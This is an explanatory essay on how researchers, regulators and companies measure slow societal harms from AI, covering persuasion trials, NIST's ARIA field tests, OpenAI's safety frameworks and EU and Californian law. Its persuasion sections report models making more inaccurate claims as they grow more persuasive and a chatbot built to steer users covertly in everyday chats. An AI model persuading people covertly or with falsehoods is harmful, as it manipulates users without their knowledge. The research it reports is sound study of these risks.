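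The models made 466,769 claims that could be checked, and an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of them accurate. The more persuasive conditions tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

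When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people. Models probably become less accurate because they make so many claims. Whatever the cause, an accuracy benchmark with neutral questions would miss the drop in accuracy.

These trials measure what people think afterwards as well as what the model outputs. But changing opinions in a paid survey does not show that a chatbot could change an election. To do that, it would have to reach voters, hold their attention, compete with the other side's attempts to persuade them, and have an effect that lasts until they vote.

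*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested reach and attention directly. The researchers paid 3,160 American voters to have at least ten conversations a week with a purpose-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, as in a typical survey experiment. That single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

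Low exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Adjusting for people who never heard the argument roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a discussion. When basic income came up, the covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

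The experiment gives one estimate of k, about 0.1, for the step from a survey experiment to everyday use. That estimate comes from a single policy and a deliberately restrained chatbot. A company could make its chatbot more forceful, but users might notice, since even the restrained version made them slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on more divisive issues, but say that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

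Most persuasion trials also leave out competing persuaders. In an election, rival campaigns could use equally good chatbots, and their effects might largely cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that power could then shift to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. A trial of one chatbot at a time would not reveal such a shift.

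When the same team contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The 2025 study had found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month, so a conversation shortly before polling day would matter more than one several months earlier.

For persuasion to harm society, people must also act on their changed opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type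 in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

This is the closest equivalent to CAST for AI persuasion, though it is weaker evidence. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, from 16 to 24 points, which left little difference to predict. Attitude trials may therefore show that a chatbot can influence behaviour, but not which chatbot will influence it most.

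Persuasion is a better proxy for societal harm when the cost of reaching people is included. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate comes from simulations and predates the eight-week experiment. It suggests chatbots could make campaigning somewhat cheaper, a much smaller change than a 9.4-point shift in opinion seems to imply.

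### Comparing people with and without a model

A randomised trial comparing people with and without a model can show what the model added, which the FBI's fraud complaints could not. The short-story experiment was such a trial, and it even detected a loss of variety because the researchers compared whole groups of stories.

The measured effect of AI depends on what it is compared with. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders, AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat unrelated to politics, while professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points more. A campaign that already employs canvassers would therefore gain about six points per conversation by switching to AI, less than half the gain measured against the unrelated chat. AI's advantage over canvassers was proportionally larger for donations. Out of a £1 bonus, AI raised the average gift to Save the Children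 by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers.

A model's skill also doesn't automatically pass to the people who use it. The researchers gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards the debaters used 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. The study compared the debaters before and after coaching and had no randomly chosen uncoached group. Still, an evaluator who knew only that the AI was better than the debaters might have expected them to learn more from it.

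The AI's advantage also depended on the medium. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Results from typed chat may therefore not apply to phone calls, where a caller can't say that much so quickly.

Trials have trouble measuring rare harms, which required 31 million people in the earlier calculation, and effects that spread beyond the participants. Randomising groups rather than individuals can help to capture effects that spread. Suppose a publisher with 40 local newspapers gave a new model to 20 of them, chosen by lot, for six months before its general release. The publisher could compare printed errors and survey readers across the two groups of newspapers. The results would reflect editors' habits and readers' reactions, which no test of outputs covers.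 They would not show what happens when every newspaper in the country uses the model and readers have no unaffected paper to turn to.

### Simulated societies

In a simulated society, language models simulate the people. Researchers give each simulated person, or agent, a profile and a memory, let the agents exchange messages over many rounds, and record outcomes such as how far a rumour spreads. They can then rerun the simulation with one thing changed. This would be an ideal way to attribute a harm to AI if the agents behaved like people.

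*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a very small simulation of this kind. The model under test plays an influencer who tries to change a voter's mind over several rounds, and OpenAI's o4-mini always plays the voter. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time. Using the same voter makes the comparison between models fair, but the test then covers only how o4-mini responds to persuasion. Adding more agents may not help much if they share a model, since language models gave more similar answers than people did in the creativity tests described earlier.

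The eight-week experiment included a partial check on this kind of forecast. Before the treatment began, Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations through the persuasive chatbot to see how often it would bring up basic income. The replays ranked participants well by how many persuasive conversations they would later have. The third with the most predicted went on to have 2.4 times as many as the bottom third, but their opinions did not shift any more.

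The researchers' overall forecast was also too high. They had expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. The replays used real people's words, so a simulation that also has to invent the people will probably be less accurate. A good test would be to have agents repeat the whole experiment. If the agents changed their minds as much after passing remarks as after an open argument, the simulation would have failed to reproduce the main result.

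### Field testing at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes human users in its tests through a programme called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal around someone's dietary needs, and help plan a trip.

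NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a short list of fixed prompts. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used an application for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. NIST (2025) used annotators' judgements and testers' answers to calculate risk scores out of 10, where higher scores mean more risk, and published three examples.

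| Example | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Application B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Application C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task. But even for a single application, the scores differ between testing levels. The field-testing score was more than three times the model-testing score for the travel application and less than half the model-testing score for the meal planner, so no fixed multiplier would convert one score into the other. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since the levels used partly different questions and the meal planner's model test had only eight prompts.

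The tasks are themselves proxies. NIST uses spoilers in place of private or dangerous information, and invented landmarks in place of other confident falsehoods. This makes the tests safe to run with volunteers. However, a chatbot that withholds spoilers for *Friends* might still explain how to make a poison, and the pilot's scores can't rule that out.

Field testers also had an assigned task, so the pilot could not measure how often people would use such an application or what for. The questionnaire measured intentions by asking testers how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Nobody outside the conversation took part, so the pilot could not measure harm to other people.

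In September 2026 NIST published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations. According to an earlier NIST document on ARIA, the programme might eventually cover broader effects, such as those on the workforce.

### Measuring the society instead of the model

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* starts with a country, whereas all four approaches above start with a model. It sorts indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For cyberattacks, vulnerability includes how heavily the country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means of responding to an attack, such as the supply of cybersecurity professionals. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term preparations, such as training more professionals.

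The researchers tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and in the screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They did not give the country an overall score, partly because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough.

So far the framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks, but a government could extend it to the harms discussed here. For fraud, the government could record how many banks delay large transfers to new recipients. Such delays halved the losses in the invented example of the cloned-voice calls, and a regulator could have found out about them before anyone released the voice cloner. For the information ecosystem, the government could count the local newspapers that still employ someone to check stories.

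Such indicators are also proxies. The framework suggests using the number of people on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals. A country could have many GitHub users but few people who know how to restore a hospital's network.

### Which obstacles each measure overcomes

The table gives a judgement on how far each measure overcomes the three obstacles that can make a harm non-testable.

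| Measure | Uses evidence beyond outputs? | Observes harm before release? | Attributes it to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion trials | Yes | Changed opinions, but not a changed election | Yes, within the trial |
| Trials with and without a model | Yes | If it is common and appears quickly | Yes, within the trial |
| Simulated societies | Mostly no | No, they only forecast it | Only in the simulation |
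| Field testing | Yes | Effects on the testers | Only with a comparison group |
| Societal capacity | Yes | No, only the conditions for it | No |

Trials are the best of these measures for attributing effects to a model because they include a comparison, but their results cover only the people or groups that take part. Measures of societal capacity cover a whole country but can't show what effect any model had on it. A government could use both, for example by estimating from a trial how many more people a cloned voice would deceive, and from its own records how often banks would stop the payment.

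### Defining the harm before measuring it

Evaluators also have to decide what a proxy stands in for. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and her colleagues argued in 2024 that the concepts people try to measure in AI are often abstract and contested. In 2025, Wallach joined Weidinger and colleagues in calling for an evaluation science. They want evaluators to define the concept first, break it into measurable parts, and build an instrument for each part. Evaluators would then compare the early results with what happens after release, and revise the instruments or the definition.

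Erosion of trust shows why it matters to define a harm before choosing a measure of it. Only an unwarranted fall in trust counts as harm, but an evaluator who started with an existing survey question might also count readers who had sensibly stopped believing a bad newspaper.

The first definition doesn't have to be perfect. Early thermometers gave different readings, so their makers realized they needed a more reliable liquid. Scientists also learned more about temperature by calibrating them. Car safety once meant preventing driver error, but it later included protecting passengers, and then pedestrians and cyclists.

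AI evaluation is at an early stage of this process. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. Money is one obstacle. Running HELM, a large set of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone, and trials with thousands of paid participants also cost money.

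The final step, comparison with real harm, is harder. Researchers validating a heart drug can combine dozens of trials, each with its own patients and death count. But a country has only one history, in which people use many models at once, so nobody can compare one model's persuasion score with its effect on an election.

Researchers can still validate a proxy by testing the links between it and the harm one at a time. The eight-week experiment tested the link between a survey conversation and everyday use, and the petition study tested the link between attitudes and action. Each link adds uncertainty, as each row did in the fraud calculation. The cholesterol trials suggest that a link that holds for one model may need to be checked again for the next.

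Unvalidated proxies can still help researchers decide what to study further. Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates in early trials, which are used to decide whether a drug warrants a large and expensive one. Persuasion scores could serve the same purpose. If a new model moved opinions twice as far as its predecessor in a nine-minute conversation, its developer would have good reason to run an eight-week field experiment before releasing it to everyone.

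## How safety frameworks, laws and company reports treat harms that are hard to test

Whether a developer runs such an experiment depends partly on what its own policies and the law require it to look for. Several large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Governments have started to write similar duties into law. If these rules cover only the dangers tests can detect, developers could follow them and still do nothing about fraud, polluted information or lost trust.

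### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about how the company chooses which dangers to test for. OpenAI measures a few "tracked" capabilities before each major release. If a model crosses a threshold called "High", the company promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

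1. *Plausible.* Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* Evaluators can test for capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new.* Nobody could have brought about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
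5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

By OpenAI's judgement, three areas meet all five: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Fraud is the easiest of the slow, diffuse harms to compare with OpenAI's severity criterion because its losses are measured in dollars. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, losses would have to be more than 200 times the $893 million that the FBI linked to AI in 2025. Even the Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $6.3 billion is about 3 per cent of that threshold. Both figures cover one country and one year, though, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a place or a period. Worldwide losses over a decade would be much larger. Nobody has a figure in deaths or dollars for polluted information or lost trust, and those may be the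 wrong units for measuring the harm of an unfair election.

The "measurable" criterion requires a test whose score tracks the potential for harm, much as doctors require a surrogate endpoint to track patients' health. Persuasion trials can measure how far a chatbot moves opinions in a survey, but the result is a poor guide to its effect in everyday use.

Tests for biological weapons have not met the doctors' standard either. Nobody has compared models' scores with the number of attacks that followed, and doing so would require real attacks. OpenAI relies on experts, who divide the making of a weapon into five stages, from idea to release, and test whether the model helps with each. This is reasonable where the obstacles are technical and well understood, but it would be much harder to list the stages by which people in a country stop believing genuine recordings.

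The other two criteria are easier to meet than they look. The "net new" criterion takes cost into account, so although fraud was possible long before 2021, a fraud that once needed a thousand workers and now needs ten might qualify. A slow harm can also meet the last criterion if nobody can undo it. The answers that programmers no longer post in public may be an example, since the conversations that replaced them are private, but somebody would have to show in advance that the loss was permanent. A slow, diffuse harm could therefore meet any one of the criteria, but meeting all five at once is difficult.

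### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from the framework in April 2025. The company said that the framework is for risks that match its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, so saying that the company dropped it for being hard to measure would be a guess. The framework also lists "research categories", which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. Some of them need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list in the same update, but did not include persuasion.

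According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company still addresses persuasion, using rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, reports three reactions to OpenAI's decision on persuasion. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, said that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology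 worried that companies increasingly give a risk lower priority just as their systems come close to posing it.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the change. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because such persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than helping with a weapon.

OpenAI's point about societal solutions is sensible, and it resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. But it concerns where to intervene, and a government preparing voters or a platform trying to catch influence operations would still benefit from knowing whether the next model is twice as persuasive as the last. Radsch's objection has a similar limit. If the danger depends on whether the listener is a child or lives under a dictatorship, a single score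 before release would miss much of it too.

In May 2026 the subject returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law and lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It probably does not include a newspaper's chatbot that invents quotations by accident, or a politician who calls a real recording fake.

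The document has a table of tiers describing increasingly dangerous capabilities for each of the other three risks, but not for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release. However, OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and published three of them anyway, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the missing table.

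Monitoring provides evidence that a test before release cannot, such as who is using a model and whether many accounts are working together. But a company can watch only its own users. It may see an account generating 5,000 political posts, but not how many voters read them, and it would miss the operation if the propagandists switched to a model run on their own computers.

When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it described the April 2025 framework as still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI does not seem to have replaced that framework by early December 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company promised to "evolve" the framework, so a revision is likely. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security, and the announcement does not mention persuasion.

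### Three legal definitions

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model and assess and reduce the risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, identify three conditions in the Act's definition. The risk must significantly affect something like public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. It must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

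Pollution of the information ecosystem could meet the first two conditions but might fail the third. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a looser reading, but they conclude that the risk must be significantly greater with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. If a chatbot from 2023 can fill websites with plausible gardening advice about as well as the latest model, the risk would not be systemic in the Act's sense, even if the two models filled much of the web. Voice cloners probably need much less computation than the threshold, so the extra duties are unlikely to apply to the software used in the grandparent scams.

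Hacker and colleagues consider this condition a mistake. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down because of how its parts interact. Just as a small bank can start a panic, a small or old AI model can do widespread damage. The researchers would define systemic risk without reference to how advanced a model is, and decide separately which companies should have to act, so that small firms, for example, could be spared the cost.

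They also criticise the requirement of a significant impact on the "Union market". A narrow reading would exclude damage to democratic debate that is not reflected in sales or prices. They argue for a broad reading, in which the market includes the rights that European law protects.

A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. Its chapter on systemic risk, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), treats model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life. Providers must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as one example. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the list of risks that providers must always assess has only four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber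 offence; and harmful manipulation.

This list was a compromise between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted to give equal attention to risks to fundamental rights. Risks to fundamental rights may affect more people sooner, but covering them would make companies' costs harder to predict. In the spring of 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft had made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The final list includes manipulation, but not large-scale discrimination, false statements that models produce by accident, or environmental damage.

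Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap. A provider should still identify such risks when it works through the broader categories, but they doubt that providers will do so in practice. The Code does allow for slow harms, because its list of characteristics that can make a risk systemic includes compounding effects and difficulty of reversal as well as high velocity. A gradual loss of reliable sources, for example, could compound and be difficult to reverse.

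California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has a narrower scope and addresses "catastrophic risk". OpenAI's compliance document for the law covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". These thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's own framework, so the law is stricter in that respect. But the words "single incident" exclude damage that builds up from many small events. If fraudsters used a model to steal $40,000 from each of 25,000 people, the victims would lose $1 billion in total, but each theft would presumably be a separate incident.

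### Rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced their technology is. These services must assess four kinds of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's wellbeing.

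A platform therefore has to consider some harms that testing a model cannot reveal. It also has much of the missing evidence, since it knows how many people saw a fake video and whether its own recommendations spread it. It can assess the danger to an election without knowing which model made the video, so the difficulty of tracing harm to a single model matters less.

| Rule | Who has to act | Harm covered | Would a slow, diffuse harm count? |
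|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Only if it met all five criteria |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Large effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | Possibly, but it may not be on the list of four risks |
| California's SB 53, as OpenAI applies it | Developers of frontier models | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Not if it came from many separate incidents |
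| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Effects on rights, elections, civic discourse, health and minors | Yes, if it arose from the service |

The Digital Services Act lists broad systemic risks without defining the term, and critics cited by Hacker and colleagues say that this leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can also describe the same risk in incompatible ways, and the Act provides no principled way to choose between them. A platform can argue for years about whether it has harmed civic discourse, because that is much harder to establish than whether it has 45 million users.

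Some products come under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. When a search engine shows AI-written summaries above its results, an error in the model can reach millions of people who never chose to use a chatbot. Hacker and colleagues also cite Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. Under the AI Act, a large platform that follows the Digital Services Act is generally presumed to have met its duties for a built-in model, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform assesses the model and its own reach together. If one team checks the model's safety and another checks how posts spread, both may miss harms that arise from the combination.

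All three laws now apply. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force by September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), though signing the Code is voluntary. In late May, Marchetti wrote in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (2026) that California's law had taken effect five months earlier and that EU enforcement was due to begin in about ten weeks. It is too early to know whether regulators will ask for evidence about risks beyond the four in the Code.

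### What developers and outsiders evaluate

In their 2023 survey of safety evaluations, Weidinger and colleagues found that three-quarters tested only text. Coverage was uneven even for well-studied harms. Of the 83 evaluations they counted of how models represent groups of people, 17 per cent were about links between gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman. Religion, age, disability and social class got much less attention.

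*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to mid-December 2023 and reviewed more than 200 evaluations, most of which still examined a model's outputs in isolation. Both surveys predate the large persuasion trials and NIST's field tests, so they describe the field at an early stage.

Reuel and colleagues have more recent figures, from searches that ended in October 2025. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 sources published afterwards, mostly by outsiders. They scored the level of detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A zero meant a report didn't cover the subject, and a three meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation properly.

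Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The gap probably exaggerates the difference in effort. The researchers found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of each subject, so nearly all of them covered it, while a developer's report got a zero for every subject it skipped. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the evaluation was.

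Reuel and colleagues left effects on trust, inequality and jobs out of their study, because these depend on how people use a model and a developer often can't assess them without knowing the application. This was a reasonable limit, but it means that their count, the largest of social-impact evaluations, does not show how many evaluations of effects on society exist or whether the number is growing.

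### Impossibility and neglect

The seven subjects still help separate what developers cannot do from what they choose not to do. Environmental impact is the clearest case of neglect. Developers can measure how much electricity their models use, but reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although measuring it had not become any harder.

The researchers interviewed ten people who work for model developers, and some were frank about the reasons. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing, to avoid looking bad. Another said that bias was not a priority and that the political climate led the company to play it down. The same person said that evaluations often go ahead only if they encourage customers to adopt the product, directly affect business results or are required by law. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives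 are, but they suggest that not knowing how to evaluate a harm isn't the only reason developers don't do it.

The lack of information about working conditions is only partly a testing problem. Only about 15 of the 186 developers' reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of reliable methods for evaluating such work. But a company can disclose how many labellers it employed and in which countries without any new method, and outsiders cannot find this out without its help.

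Some of the gap in testing for harms to society cannot be closed before release, because a developer cannot observe next year's election, for example. Closing other parts has turned out to be a matter of effort. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues called the gaps they had found "tractable", and researchers have since run persuasion trials with tens of thousands of people and an eight-week experiment in everyday use. The difficulty of measuring an election does not excuse a developer that has run no such study of its own, because the study would measure something else. The developer could fairly object that the results are hard to interpret.

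Nobody can say what share of the whole gap is due to neglect. Working that out would require a list of every evaluation developers could have run, with its cost and likely value, and even the researchers who study these gaps have no such list.

### Whether rules should wait for measurement

Measurable thresholds can force a company to act, even though they leave out some harms. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. This evidence and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led the company to slow its work. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and added monitoring. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold and described the stronger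 safeguards this required.

OpenAI has not defined a level of harmful manipulation at which it must act, so no test result could have set off the same process. A promise to take societal harm seriously is also hard to break, since a company can always say that it has kept it. But even a clear threshold is only as strong as the rules for setting and applying it. OpenAI writes its own thresholds, its leaders can reject the advice of its safety group, and it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

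Berman, Cooper and colleagues, in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, a short paper from 2024, reach a different conclusion. They argue that lists of societal harms encourage evaluators to concentrate on whatever they can detect in the model itself. These lists also put developers at the centre, as the people who predict the harms and decide which of them matter. (Hutiri and colleagues' classification of harms from speech generators is one of the lists they cite.)

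Berman and colleagues base their case partly on the argument from context. They add that some harms can't be measured on a common scale. A developer might collect more text in an Indigenous language so that its model works as well in that language as in English. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their own language data and cultural knowledge than about having access to language technology. A benchmark can show that the model has improved, but not whether the improvement was worth the loss of control. Berman and colleagues say the community should decide this.

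They therefore want governance to come first, with evaluations as one source of information. Governments or affected groups would oversee how people use generative AI, monitor what happens and deliberate about trade-offs. This would avoid a long wait for a valid test of something like trust, during which the harm could continue. But the paper deliberately leaves out practical recommendations, so it doesn't explain who would speak for a divided community or what would happen if a company ignored the result. Without measurement, the overseers would also struggle to tell whether their decisions had helped.

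The two approaches conflict less when rules govern what companies do rather than how much harm they cause. A regulator could require voice-cloning companies to get proof of the speaker's consent, and banks to hold large transfers to new recipients for a day. An inspector can check both without knowing how much of last year's fraud was due to AI. The regulator would still need figures on losses to decide whether the delay was worth the inconvenience to customers making legitimate transfers.
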